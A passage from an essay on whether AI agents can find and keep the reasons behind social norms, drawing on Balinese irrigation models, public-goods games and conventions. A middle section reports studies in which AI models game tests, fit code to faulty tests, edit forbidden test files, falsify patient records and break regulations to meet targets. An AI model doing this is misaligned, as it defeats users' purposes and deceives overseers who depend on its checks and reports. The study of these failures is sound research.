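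They then turned on the copying rule and started each subak with a random schedule. Blocks of subaks with the same schedule formed and settled within ten simulated years, and the average yield rose from 4.9 to 8.6 tonnes. The blocks closely resembled the real groupings under the temples, even though the simulated farmers had no information about pests and the model contained no temples, priests or gods.

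The model gives defenders of the temples a working feedback loop, which Elster requires of a functional explanation. Groups with well-timed schedules harvest more, neighbours copy them, and the schedule spreads. The model shows that this loop could have produced the pattern, but not that the pattern arose that way historically.

Lansing and Kremer also checked the model against two harvests in 1989 and found a correlation of about 0.90 between predicted and actual yields. But a good fit to one year's harvests doesn't establish what happens when the whole island changes its schedule, which is a far larger change than any difference between subaks that year. The disaster of the 1970s and 1980s is more direct evidence, and the model agrees with what happened. However, Lansing and Kremer already knew about the disaster when they built the model, so this agreement doesn't show that the model could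 have predicted it.

Lansing and Miller later varied the strength of the pests in the same model. With weak pests, only a few adjacent fields coordinated. With pests at their present level, large blocks formed along the rivers, and stronger pests changed little more. So the model can also show when the norm would stop being worth keeping, which Chesterton's reformer needs to know. Without pests, there would be little reason to synchronise.

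### A simpler model and satellite images

Lansing and colleagues returned to the question in 2017 with a much simpler model. It has no rivers, only a square grid of 100 by 100 farms, each of which follows one of four irrigation schedules. A farm's harvest is

H = 5 − a/(0.1 + p) − bw,

where *p* is the share of nearby farms on the same schedule and *w* is the share of all farms on it. The constants *a* and *b* set the severity of pests and of water shortage. A high *p* protects against pests, while a high *w* means more competition for water.

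In one of their simulations, *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 9.6. Putting these values into the formula shows why the farms form blocks:

| Arrangement | p | w | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four schedules scattered at random | about 0.25 | 0.25 | about 1.2 |
| Four schedules in large blocks | close to 1 | 0.25 | about 2.1 |
| One schedule for everyone | 1 | 1 | below zero, a total failure |

When farmers in the simulation copied their most successful neighbour, the farms moved from the first arrangement to something like the second in about ten planting cycles, or five years at two crops a year. Harvests improved almost as fast when farmers copied whatever most of their neighbours did. They improved much less when farmers copied a neighbour at random, and not at all when they copied the minority. The success of copying the majority suggests that a farmer could have kept a good schedule going without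 noticing that it was good.

The researchers compared the grid with satellite images of six rice-growing regions, in which growing, harvested, flooded and drained fields appear as patches of different colours. In both the images and the model when *b* was about 20 times *a*, patches more than twice a given size were roughly half as common as patches above that size. At that ratio in the model, pests and water shortage also balance and total harvests approach their maximum.

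The match is impressive but not conclusive. Lansing and colleagues acknowledge that patterns of this kind can arise for many reasons, and they tuned the model to Bali. They also doubt that the model applies everywhere. Balinese rivers refill from groundwater within a kilometre or two of a weir, so small groups of subaks can solve the problem among themselves. On a desert river, farmers upstream can affect people far downstream whom they never meet.

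### Objections to the simulation

Janssen and Anderies asked whether the result depended on how the simulated farmers made decisions. They compared two kinds of subak. One copied successful schedules, as in the original model, but could also copy from subaks beyond its immediate neighbours. The other decided each month whether to plant, based on the water available and the pests nearby. They then added or removed routes by which pests could spread between subaks, and ran each version a hundred times, simulating a hundred years in each run.

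The copying subaks did best with the pest routes of the original model. When the researchers added routes, the copiers synchronised over too large an area and ran short of water. The subaks that watched conditions coped better with the extra routes, and they improved when there were fewer. Janssen and Anderies conclude that the success of copying may be an artefact of Bali's particular ecology. They add that nobody has a systematic understanding of how real subaks decide. *Coordination in irrigation systems* (2006), which reanalyses the original model, found that the farmers' ability to organise themselves was sensitive to how pests behave and how farmers decide.

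This criticism affects Lansing and Kremer's claim that farmers would find the right groups again by themselves more than their claim that temple-sized groups suit the local water and pests. The first depends on an assumption about how farmers choose, while the researchers tested the second with schedules they imposed themselves. Both claims matter to someone thinking of abolishing the temples, because abolition would do much less harm if the good schedule reappeared within five years.

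Another objection, made by Hauser-Schäublin (2012) in *Comment on Lansing/de Vet's paper*, is that Lansing credits irrigation to temples and democratic farmers' associations and gives lords and rulers no part in it. Lansing and colleagues point to royal inscriptions from the ninth to the fourteenth centuries, which encouraged villagers to build irrigation systems and left them to manage the water. A colonial engineer also described monthly meetings at which farmers agreed to take turns when water was short. This is decent evidence that farmers did much of the managing, but it doesn't show that rulers never mattered. If a lord's authority once helped maintain the schedule, a model with only farmers and pests could be right about the harvest but wrong about how easily the schedule would survive a political change.

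Critics have also questioned whether synchronised fallows control pests, citing studies in Java that found more of the wasps that prey on planthoppers where farmers did not synchronise. A shared fallow may therefore kill the pests' enemies as well. Lansing replies that in his own surveys in Bali in the 1990s, subaks that synchronised had fewer rice pests of every kind. He also argues that the effect depends heavily on area. In Java, synchronised planting controlled pests over 10 to 100 hectares with short fallow periods, but worked poorly over thousands of hectares after long ones, probably because the pests' enemies recovered too late. If he is right, synchronising on the wrong scale could do harm, and an agent that knew only the general principle would not know which scale to recommend.

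### What an agent could have worked out in 1970

Suppose a capable AI agent had advised the Balinese government before it changed the schedule. It was textbook knowledge that crops need water and pests need food. An agent that knew this could have written down the game between the two farmers in a few minutes.

It would have been harder to realise that the game was relevant. The planners were thinking about seed, fertiliser and water, and had classed the temples as religious. An agent that made the same choice would have left out pests, which the norm existed to control, and more computing power would not have helped. In the 2017 formula, leaving out pests means setting *a* to zero. Scattered schedules and large blocks then give the same harvest, 2.6, so the simulation would have wrongly shown that coordination between neighbours makes no difference.

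A better approach is to start with what the norm physically changes, whatever its followers say it is for. The temple schedule changes when each field is wet, planted and bare. The agent could list everything that depends on those dates, and any reasonable list would include insects and soil. Wei and colleagues explain that alternating wet and dry phases affects the soil's acidity, oxygen, nutrients and microbes, as well as a layer of clay that keeps nutrients from leaching away. The model that Janssen and Anderies describe includes none of these soil effects, which shows that even a successful reconstruction can leave out part of a norm's value. An agent could have used the model to design a schedule that beat the temples on water and pests but slowly damaged the soil.

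The agent would also have needed field data, because it could not have deduced from general principles how far planthoppers travel or how long a fallow has to last. Small experiments can mislead. On plots ten metres square, synchronised planting did not suppress green leafhoppers, whose numbers rose in the second generation. Lansing considers this result irrelevant to Bali, where an effective fallow has to cover a whole subak or several. An agent that had read only about the small plots might have concluded that the temple schedule did nothing for pest control.

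A simulation can help before anyone has good data. The agent could run it with weak, moderate and strong pests and see whether its advice changes. The value of coordination depends heavily on the pests, so the agent should tell the government to measure them before abolishing the schedule. This advice is much more modest than a prediction of the collapse, but it would have been enough to prevent a very expensive mistake.

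In 1970, the agent could not have observed the failure. The Santa Fe Institute, where Lansing is an external professor, says that falling harvests led him to suspect that abandoning the old methods was to blame. He therefore knew which norm to investigate and which effect to look for. Without the failed harvests, an agent would have had to consider all of Bali's customs, including many with no bearing on rice.

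The government could have deliberately caused a small failure by dropping the schedule in one district and keeping it in the others. The trial would have needed to cover whole groups of subaks and last several years, because harvests rose at first and a one-year trial would have favoured the new policy. The harm was delayed, as it is with manioc processing, but it appeared after about two years instead of twenty, and farmers could see it and reverse it. Many other norms would be harder to test than this one.

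Officials eventually took the simulation seriously. Wei and colleagues describe a demonstration at the temple of Batur, where a high priest and two representatives of the irrigation project agreed that the model was useful but wanted the researchers to check its results with farmers and regional offices. The officials thought it too technical for farmers to use directly and proposed installing it in the government's irrigation offices, although Lansing and Kremer had hoped it would strengthen the farmers' position. Once a computer can calculate the schedule, an office can claim the decision that a temple meeting used to make, and nothing in the calculation measures this loss of authority.

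### Simulating the people

The simulated farmers in these models follow one-line rules, and Janssen and Anderies showed that the choice of rule matters. A language model seems able to simulate richer behavior. A researcher could describe a farmer to it, ask what he would do if the temple stopped setting the dates, and repeat this for every farmer in the valley. Most norms depend more on how people respond to one another than on insects, so this method would be useful far beyond agriculture.

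But language models tend to make societies look more alike than they are, as the comparison with survey results showed. If a simulated Balinese farmer behaves partly like a generic farmer, he may respond to the loss of a temple schedule like someone who had never had one.

A further problem would remain even for a model that described every existing society perfectly. Write *N* = 1 where people keep the norm and *N* = 0 where they don't, and let *Y* be how they behave. Text from societies that keep the norm can teach a model

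P(Y | N = 1),

but a government that is thinking of abolishing the norm needs

P(Y | people drop the norm).

If every society in the training data keeps a norm, the data contain no direct evidence of what happens without it. If some societies lack the norm, they may also differ from the rest in other ways, as Europe and Mexico did in the case of maize. Economists call a version of this problem the Lucas critique. A regularity in people's behaviour under one policy may disappear under another, because the behaviour was partly a response to the policy.

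The Balinese surveys show how this could go wrong. Within each subak, farmers in the middle and downstream sections worried almost exclusively about water. A language model trained on their answers could play such a farmer very convincingly, and the simulated farmer would probably welcome an offer to end the shared fallow in return for a more reliable water supply. But the real farmers worried so little about pests partly because synchronised planting was keeping the pests down. In another survey, 39 out of 40 farmers said that their harvests were about the same as their neighbours'. A simulation might portray them as people who get along and would go on sharing water under any rules, although the equal harvests are partly a result of the existing rules.

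The simulated farmers would therefore be most misleading where the norm works best. When a norm succeeds, the attitudes recorded under it include little fear of what it prevents, just as Henrich's imaginary mother had no sick neighbours to learn from. To avoid this, a researcher has to connect the simulated farmers to a model of the physical consequences, so that pests spread, harvests diverge and the farmers have to react to events that none of them has described. The farmers' first reactions would still be those of people who had lived under the norm, and the simulation would also have to get their later reactions right.

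Testing whether a model can predict people's answers to new survey questions would not detect this error, because those people still live under the norm. A better test would use places where people have dropped a norm, and give the model only what they wrote beforehand. Bali would be unsuitable because any current language model may have been trained on text about Lansing's work.

Forecasting records also need to be judged by how far ahead the forecasts look. In the early 1970s, a forecaster should have expected Bali to harvest more rice in the first year of the new policy, but should have been much less confident about the following decade. A system could answer a thousand first-year questions correctly without showing any skill at questions about the following decade. Forecasts about norms whose effects take a century could not be checked within the forecasters' lifetimes.

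Simulated people may be best used to find out which assumptions matter. In the 2017 model, harvests rose whether farmers copied the best neighbour or the majority, so a planner does not need to know which they do. But in Janssen and Anderies's experiments, the decision rule changed the result. An agent that found its results differed by decision rule would know to ask the farmers how they decide before it advised anyone to drop the norm.

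## Whether an agent that knows the reason keeps the norm

The hope that capable agents will keep valuable norms for the right reasons assumes both that an agent can find a norm's rationale and that it will then follow the norm because of that rationale. Evidence for the first claim does little to support the second. Many doctors, for example, have smoked even though they could explain how smoking causes lung cancer. Similarly, an agent that had correctly simulated the Balinese planting schedule and knew what every farmer would lose if the temples stopped setting the dates would still have to decide what to advise.

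### Right reasons and moral understanding

Philosophers use the term "moral worth" when they discuss acting for the right reasons. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because he fears losing customers does the right thing, but most people would give him little moral credit for it. Julia Markovits, whose definition Fearnley quotes, thinks an action has moral worth exactly when the agent's reasons for doing it are the reasons that morally justify it.

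By this standard, an agent keeps a norm for the right reasons when it follows the norm because of the norm's rationale. A Tukanoan mother who processes manioc to protect her family from poison meets the standard, but one who does it to avoid a scolding does not, although her family is just as safe. Markovits also wants the reasons to match in strength. A mother who cares about the poison but cares more about a free afternoon will skip steps on a busy day.

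Motives matter because they affect what an agent does when circumstances change. Fearnley argues that anyone who accepts a definition like Markovits's should also consider what would have happened in other circumstances. The mother who fears a scolding may stop when nobody is watching. Some philosophers think that wanting to do what is right is enough to act for the right reasons, even if the agent isn't moved by the particular facts that make the act right. On their view, an agent could keep the manioc steps for the right reasons through deference, knowing nothing about cyanide.

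Alison Hills (2009) distinguishes knowing why something is wrong from understanding why. Someone can know that plagiarism is wrong because it is a form of stealing just by being told. To understand why it is wrong, they must be able to follow an explanation, give it in their own words, draw the conclusion from the reason, do the same in similar cases, and supply the reason when given the conclusion. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* objects that this account is too narrow, partly because it leaves out the importance of first-hand experience.

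Hills's abilities are close to what reconstructing a rationale requires, but an agent can have them without being motivated to keep the norm. A trader who sells half-processed manioc flour might have them all, and use his knowledge of which steps remove the poison to work out which ones he can skip without his customers noticing. Knowing the reason for a norm can even make an agent more likely to drop it.

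### Ends the agent does not share

Suppose an anthropologist shows that a painful initiation survived because it made young men fight harder, so villages with the custom took land from villages without it. A father who wants no part in raiding would then have less reason to put his son through the initiation. Or suppose a rule requires parents to teach it to every child and shun anyone who doubts it. Such a rule could last for centuries because it spreads well, even if it benefits no one.

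Dropping these norms may well be right. Their function, whether conquest or the spread of a rule, explains why they survived but doesn't give the boy a good reason to follow them. The father should still check for other effects, because men who went through the initiation together might also share food in a famine.

The more serious problem arises when a norm serves a good goal that the agent does not share. An agent rewarded only for a family's free time could learn all the toxicology of manioc and still keep skipping the processing steps, because knowing that the family will fall ill in twenty years would not make it care about their health.

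### Free-riding on a known benefit

An agent may want a norm's benefit and still prefer that others make the sacrifice. Suppose a village with ten fishing boats closes its reef for a season so that the fish can breed. Each skipper who stays ashore gives up a catch worth 1. The fish he spares later yield a catch worth 3, but all ten boats share it equally, so he gets back only 0.3.

| | The boat stays ashore | The boat poaches |
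|---|---|---|
| The other nine stay ashore | 2 | 2.7 |
| The other nine poach | −0.7 | 0 |

A skipper who cares only about his own catch gets 0.7 more by poaching, whatever the others do. But if all ten reason this way, each gets 0 instead of 2. The same problem arises whenever a sacrifice of 1 brings a group of *n* members a total of *r*, where *r*/*n* < 1 < *r*.

A skipper who believes that a spirit sinks poachers' boats will stay ashore. A skipper who has learned the biology knows that the closure depends on the whole fleet and hardly on him. The rationale he now understands is a good reason for the village to have the rule, but it gives a selfish skipper no reason to obey it. A fine of more than 0.7 for every poacher would give him one. This helps explain why groups punish people who break norms instead of just explaining the norms to them.

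An AI agent working for one skipper could face the same temptation on his behalf. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models (language models trained to work through a problem before answering) become free-riders in public goods games, which have this structure. This is a warning, but how a model plays a game may not predict what it advises when asked to look after a whole village.

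AI agents might also have a way out of the trap that ten separate skippers don't have. If all ten consult the same model and it gives each of them the same advice, advising one to poach means advising all of them to poach. The model should then compare a payoff of 0 if everyone poaches with 2 if everyone observes the closure, and choose the closure. But if only one skipper uses the model and the other nine follow custom, he again gets 2.7 by poaching.

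### A cheaper substitute

An agent can share the village's goals, refuse to free-ride, and still drop a valuable norm because a less burdensome substitute seems to provide the same benefit. Suppose a norm has a known benefit of 10 a year, an unknown benefit of 7 and a burden of 8. A substitute provides only the known benefit, with a burden of 2.

| | Net benefit the agent can see | True net benefit |
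|---|---|---|
| Norm | 10 − 8 = 2 | 10 + 7 − 8 = 9 |
| Substitute | 10 − 2 = 8 | 10 − 2 = 8 |

The agent switches because it compares 8 with 2, when it should compare 8 with 9. It believes it gains 6 a year, but it loses 1.

The known benefit cancels out, because both options provide it. If the norm costs *C*, the substitute costs *c* and the unknown benefit is *U*, switching is a mistake exactly when

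U > C − c.

In the example, the unknown benefit of 7 is larger than the saving of 6.

Switching can be reasonable even for an agent that suspects the norm has a hidden benefit. Suppose it assigns probability *q* to a hidden benefit of 7. Switching saves 6, so the agent should keep the norm only if 7*q* is greater than 6, or *q* is above about 86%. An agent that thought the chance was even would be right to switch, given what it knew. If the substitute cost 7 instead of 2, switching would save only 1, and the agent should keep the norm if *q* were above about 14%. Suspicion of hidden benefits is therefore a much better reason to turn down a small saving than a large one.

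A partial explanation makes this mistake possible. An agent with no idea what a norm does would not know what a substitute had to achieve. Once the agent knows about the benefit of 10, it can look for the easiest way to get it. For example, adding niacin to flour replaced one benefit of treating maize with alkali, but it did not replace the calcium that the treatment also provides.

Discovering the missing benefit later may not be enough to undo the damage, because people forget how to do things they have stopped doing. If reviving the norm means losing 30, the extra 1 a year takes thirty years to make up the loss. It would be safer for some households to keep the norm while others try the substitute, provided the comparison would reveal the missing benefit.

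### Rules that models can state and still break

AI systems can break rules that they are able to state correctly. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how OpenAI's reasoning model o3 cheated on programming tasks. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. In one case, o3 was supposed to write a fast program but returned an answer that the scoring software had already calculated. METR, which tests AI models, then asked o3 ten times whether this followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

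On some other tasks, o3 reliably said that its hacks were what the user wanted, so it did not always know that it was cheating. Cheating was also rare in METR's larger collection of tasks, at 0.7% of runs. But instructions not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried them. When the prompt described the work as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 runs. Human testers had money at stake on the same kinds of tasks, and METR knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way.

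Newer models vary widely in how often they break rules to meet a target. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, gave 12 models 40 office tasks in which a performance target conflicted with legal, ethical or safety rules. In one task, the agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to join a clinical trial. One agent found only 30, so it altered the records of 25 others to make them qualify. Grok 4.20 committed serious violations in 62.8% of its runs, and Claude Opus 4.7 committed none. The researchers later asked the other 11 models to judge their own violations, and the models called between 61% and 96% of them unethical.

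AI models did the scoring in that study, with no human check, so the exact rates are uncertain. The violation rate was 66.7% when the agents were preparing a journal submission and 4.5% when they were preparing a grant renewal, although the statistical work was nearly the same. Still, the difference is hard to explain by ignorance, because the agents presumably knew as much about faking data in one task as in the other.

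*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) compared what models say about shortcuts with what they do. GPT-5.6 Sol rejected the shortcut in all 200 hypothetical dilemmas. But on coding tasks in which one test contradicted the written specification, it fitted its code to the faulty test in 103 of 120 attempts. Two Claude models never did this. Across the five models that cheated, the reasoning identified the conflict in 97% of the cheating attempts.

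A model can recognise that two instructions conflict without knowing which takes priority. The instructions told the models to follow the specification, but also said that the work would be accepted when every test passed. Ozer and Nti later added a short instruction that the specification took priority and that reporting a conflict was acceptable. The models then cheated in none of 280 attempts, so much of the earlier cheating seems to have come from how they resolved the unclear priority. The unclear priority does not excuse the 27 attempts in which two models edited the test file, which the instructions had plainly forbidden.

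In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had 12 models act as a company's purchasing assistant under an environmental regulation that required certified suppliers. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800. In 96% of 6,743 violations, the model mentioned the rule it was breaking.

Gemini 3 Flash obeyed the regulation every time when it was a plain command, but only 34% of the time when the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400. The fine equalled the saving, so any chance of escaping it made breaking the rule cheaper on average than following it. Five other models still obeyed every time, but Gemini 3 Flash seems to have treated the fine as the price of breaking the rule. By Markovits's standard, avoiding a fine was never the right reason to obey, because the fine is not what makes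 the regulation worth following.

### Reward and understanding

METR notes that o3 received no reward during the tests, so its cheating is evidence of what earlier training had rewarded. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) supports this explanation. It compared closely related models on identical tasks and found substantially more reward hacking in those that had undergone reinforcement learning after pretraining.

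*It's Just a Small Weapon* tests whether explaining a rule to a model protects it against this kind of training. The researchers taught copies of a small OpenAI model the same rules, presented either without a reason, as assigned by a constitution, or as serving America. They then rewarded the models for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems.

In 60 steps, this training raised the rate of harmful answers from 8% to 82% in a model that had never learned the rules. Models that had learned them reached 60% in the same time but had nearly caught up by 120 steps. Learning the reason behind the rules made little difference. Some effects of the earlier training lasted. For example, after a different round of training that rewarded cheating on code, the models taught the rules still cheated less on written tasks than the model that had never learned them.

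However, the researchers told the model to avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust, which is not why harming people is wrong. This artificial reason gave a small model little protection, but an agent that understood the real rationale might do better.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, show that a model can defend a belief that has little influence on what it learns later. Earlier research found that models that learn to cheat on code can start behaving badly in unrelated situations. Jose and Stastny hoped to prevent this by training a model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as an acceptable way to help developers find flaws. The model endorsed this view and defended it in debate. But after it learned to cheat, it became more broadly misaligned than models not trained on the documents. Putting a similar message in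 a model's instructions while it learned to cheat did prevent the problem.

Documents did steer later learning when they linked cheating to ethical stances that the model had not already associated with it. Jose and Stastny conclude that this method is better at adding new associations than at overriding old ones. So a good explanation of a norm may have little effect if the model has already learned something that conflicts with it.

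Models also act against their stated judgements when no performance target is involved. In *Unpredictable Safety* (2026), open-weight models often identified a harm as wrong and then gave guidance on causing it. The rate ranged from 4% for human trafficking to 79% for surveillance. Reward for high task scores is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

These experiments are good evidence that training can produce behaviour that conflicts with rules a model can state. They show much less about whether the models understand those rules. A model needs only some of the abilities on Hills's list to say that a plan breaks a rule, and none of the experiments tested whether a model could predict what would happen if everyone dropped the rule.

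An agent can understand a norm and still break it, unless understanding includes being moved by the reason for the norm. Someone optimistic about AI agents could define understanding that way and say that a model that cheats has not really understood why cheating is wrong. But then reading and simulation may not be enough to produce understanding.

### Extending and retiring norms

Optimists can reply that an agent that follows a rule without knowing the reason also fails in some cases. A cook who knows only the manioc procedure has no reason to be careful with bitter apricot kernels, which can also release cyanide. An agent that understands the poison can extend the precaution to the kernels. It can also drop the precaution when the reason no longer applies, as when the family switches to a mild variety of manioc. This fits Hills's account, in which understanding includes drawing the right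 conclusion in similar cases.

The numbers from the substitute example show how large the advantage could be. An agent that retires a norm after both its benefits have disappeared saves 8 a year, whereas an agent that mistakenly switches to the substitute loses only 1. The agent could make seven such mistakes for each norm it rightly retired and still gain overall. Even if only the known benefit has disappeared, the norm takes 8 and returns 7, so retiring it is still right.

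This calculation depends on hidden benefits being modest. If the hidden benefit were 70 instead of 7, switching would cause a loss of 64 a year, and the agent would need eight correct retirements to make up for one mistake. A good record on norms with small benefits is therefore weak evidence that an agent can be trusted with norms with larger ones.

Some experimental evidence supports the optimists. In *Model Spec Midtraining* and *Teaching Claude Why*, models that had learned from reasons behaved better in situations their training had not covered. The short instruction that stopped the cheating in Ozer and Nti's tests is also evidence for the optimists, because models that knew which instruction mattered more followed it.

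But an agent that can see where a reason stops applying can also use that ability to make excuses. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, 92% of the harmful answers from models trained on the rules came after an argument that the rules did not cover the request, compared with 34% for the model without that training. One of the agents that Ozer and Nti tested reasoned that the ban on editing the test file might be meant for normal cases and that this case was special. The same kind of argument is correct when a cook uses it to stop soaking mild manioc.

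One way to check such an argument is to ask the same question of an agent that gains nothing from the answer. If the skipper's agent says that the reef closure is pointless this season, the village can give the same facts about the fish to an agent that doesn't work for a skipper. If that agent would keep the reef closed, the first agent's argument probably reflects the skipper's interest in the catch more than the facts about the fish.

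## Norms whose value does not lie in their content

An agent with no stake in the catch can judge whether a reef closure is worthwhile, because fish breed when boats leave them alone, whatever the village thinks. Other norms can save thousands of lives, but their value comes from what other people do, expect or believe. Driving on the left, for example, is no safer in itself than driving on the right. British drivers keep left because other British drivers do, and an engineer could study left-hand driving itself for years without learning this.

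### Conventions

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) defines conventions as patterns of behaviour that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent. If the precedents had been different, people would now behave differently.

Suppose the traders in a valley hold their market on Mondays. Thursdays would suit them slightly better, because boats bring fresh goods on Wednesdays. If a share *p* of the other traders comes on Monday and the rest come on Thursday, a trader earns 10*p* by coming on Monday and 12(1 − *p*) by coming on Thursday. Monday is the better choice whenever

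p > 12/22, or about 55%.

A trader who comes on Thursday when everyone else comes on Monday earns nothing, even though Thursday is the better day. If Thursday were three times as good as Monday, she should still wait until a quarter of the others had moved.

An agent that understands that a market day is useful because traders share it will come on Monday without looking for a reason why Monday is better than other days. It will also know when to make an exception. A driver should cross into the wrong lane to avoid hitting a child, because the point of keeping to one side is to avoid collisions. A trader who sells only to the boat crews can come on Thursday, since her earnings don't depend on the other traders.

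The agent also has a reason to deviate if it can get enough others to do the same. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967 by having everyone change at once. Sometimes a minority is enough. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which the whole group adopted a minority's convention once that minority exceeded about 25% of the group.

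One trader can't move the market to another day, but an AI model that advises most of the traders could do it with a single recommendation. But if half the traders use a model that recommends Thursday and the other half use one that recommends Monday, they earn 6 and 5 instead of the 10 they all earned before. A model with this much influence should propose the change openly and wait for the traders to agree on it.

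Many norms are only partly conventional. The Balinese farmers could have chosen either of two planting dates, but they all needed to choose the same one. An agent that noticed only that the date was arbitrary might let each farmer pick his own, and the pests would return.

### Köster and colleagues' silly rules

Drivers have to keep to one side of the road or the other, so they give up very little by having a rule about which side. A taboo on a harmless food is a greater burden, because people lose the food and spend effort punishing those who eat it, when they could have no rule at all. Researchers call an enforced norm of this kind a "silly rule", although the people who follow it seldom see it that way.

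Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, tested whether such a rule could help a group. They put eight artificial agents at a time in a small simulated world with berries of 24 colours. Eating a berry earned an agent 4 points. Pink berries were poisonous, but the poison took 100 steps to act, after which the agent got only 1 point from each further berry. By then the agent had eaten many other berries, so it was very hard to tell which one had harmed it. The agents began by acting at random and learned by trial and error, seeing only the coloured pixels around them.

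An agent could also punish another by firing a beam at it, in which case the shooter lost 20 points and the target lost 35. If an agent ate a taboo berry, the other agents saw it change colour, but it did not see the change itself. An agent that then hit it with the beam gained 15 points instead of losing 20.

| Condition | Taboo berries | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | None | The agents never learned to avoid the poison |
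| Important rule | The poisonous berry | The agents spent less time poisoned and eventually earned more than with no rules |
| Silly rule | The poisonous berry and a harmless one | The agents spent even less time poisoned, and for part of the training they earned the most |

The taboo on pink berries helped because it added an immediate loss to the delayed one, much as a scolding does in manioc preparation. The benefit of the second taboo, the silly rule, is more surprising. The researchers trained 15 separate populations under each set of taboos and divided the training into ten periods. Populations with the silly rule earned more in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods, though the difference in the sixth was no longer significant after correcting for ten comparisons.

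Köster and colleagues attribute the result to a difference between enforcing rules and complying with them. Chasing an offender and aiming the beam work the same way whichever taboo berry the offender ate, whereas an agent has to learn separately to avoid each taboo colour. Agents with two taboos had more offenders to practise on early in training. As they got better at punishing, offenders learned faster what to avoid. Later in training, the agents with two taboos ate fewer taboo berries in total than the agents with one.

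The researchers also tested agents alone in an empty room with a single object. Agents trained with the silly rule were quicker to punish an offender and more reluctant to approach a pink berry. Populations that punished more in early training tended to spend less time poisoned later, but this correlation was clear only in populations with one taboo (−0.79). In populations with two taboos, it was −0.39 and not statistically significant.

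Each time an agent punished an offender, the group still lost 20 points overall. A poisoned agent loses 3 points on every berry, so a punishment makes up for this loss only if it prevents a poisoning that would have spoiled at least seven later berries. In an earlier version of the study, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) suggest that this may be why the silly rule raised total earnings only in the middle of training. When they varied the setting, the rule's benefit tended to be larger with more players, more kinds of berry or slower poison, but not consistently. For example, it was greatest with eight players and smaller with nine or ten.

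The experiment leaves out much of what makes norms difficult for real groups, which have to agree on what counts as an offence and find somebody willing to object. Köster and colleagues chose the taboos, marked offenders automatically and rewarded agents generously for punishing them. They accept that their result does not establish why silly rules evolved in human societies. Their agents also began with no knowledge, so a language model that can already point out a breach would presumably gain less from practising enforcement.

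If an adviser had analysed the harmless berry halfway through the training, it would have found 4 points' worth of food and recommended lifting the taboo. That would probably have been bad advice at that stage, though it might have been good advice later. The adviser could not have worked out whether to lift the taboo by studying the berry alone. It would have needed to compare whole groups with and without the taboo. The researchers could do this because they could train populations from scratch, but nobody can do that with a human society.

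The adviser might also notice that a taboo on any other harmless berry would have provided the same practice, and propose a taboo on something nobody wants to eat. Nobody would break that taboo, so the agents would get no practice in enforcing it.

### Silly rules as signals

Silly rules may also help people who already know how to enforce rules. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield proposed this in *Legible normativity for AI alignment* (2019). In their simulation, agents decide whether to stay in a group or leave for a safer but possibly less valuable life outside it. To decide well, they need to know whether the group still enforces its important rules, and silly rules give them more chances to find out. According to Köster and colleagues, groups whose silly rules imposed a small enough burden maintained their size better when something shook their members' confidence in enforcement.

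Suppose a newcomer thinks that a group is equally likely to be strict or lax. In a strict group, bystanders object to 80% of the breaches they see, and in a lax group to 40%. Each objection she sees doubles the odds that the group is strict. If she sees one theft in her first year and someone objects, the odds are 2 to 1. If she also sees four breaches of the dress code and someone objects each time, the odds rise to 32 to 1.

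This inference is sound only if the people who enforce the dress code would also object to theft. If the group had AI agents enforce the dress code instead, the agents would object to every breach even after people had stopped caring about theft. The newcomer could then no longer tell from its enforcement whether people would object to theft.

Köster and colleagues mention two other explanations of silly rules. One is that they are an easy way to signal who belongs to the group, which would give the family that avoids pork a reason to keep avoiding it. The other is that people keep silly rules because they can't tell them apart from important ones. If that were the whole explanation, an agent that could tell them apart would have no reason to keep the silly ones.

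### Medieval ordeals

People could know that a dress code reveals how strict their group is and keep enforcing it for that reason. The economist Peter Leeson has proposed that medieval trials by ordeal worked only while participants misunderstood them, so participants could not have accepted his explanation as easily.

When a court could not decide a case on the evidence, it might order the accused to carry a red-hot iron or plunge a hand into boiling water. People believed God would protect the innocent. Leeson argues that a guilty person who believed this expected to be burned and convicted, and so preferred to confess or settle. An innocent person expected to be unharmed, and so accepted the ordeal. The priests in charge could infer from the choice who was innocent, and could let the iron cool so that most of those who accepted would pass.

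Whether the accused accepts the ordeal depends on how likely they think they are to fail. Suppose they lose 4 units of utility by confessing, 10 by failing the ordeal and none by passing. If they expect to fail with probability *q*, they accept the ordeal when 10*q* is less than 4, that is, when *q* is below 40%.

| What the accused believe | *q* if guilty | *q* if innocent | Who accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
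| God reveals the truth | 90% | 10% | Only the innocent |
| The priest lets nearly everyone pass | 10% | 10% | Everyone |
| Hot iron burns nearly everyone | 90% | 90% | Nobody |

The court learns something from the choice only if the accused believes that God exposes the guilty. The belief doesn't have to be firm, since a guilty person who thinks there is an even chance that God will expose him will still confess.

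If Leeson is right, most people who went through with an ordeal should have passed. The surviving register from Várad in medieval Hungary fits this, since more of those who carried the hot iron passed than failed. But priests who acquitted anyone they pitied would also have produced many acquittals. To tell the two explanations apart, a historian would have to know whether the people who passed were innocent, which the court could not find out.

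A guilty person might also have believed in God's judgement and still expected to pass, for example because he had repented and thought God would forgive him. If enough of the guilty reasoned like this, accepting the ordeal would have revealed little about guilt. Leeson's mechanism is coherent and fits the acquittals, but it has not passed a test that would rule out rival explanations.

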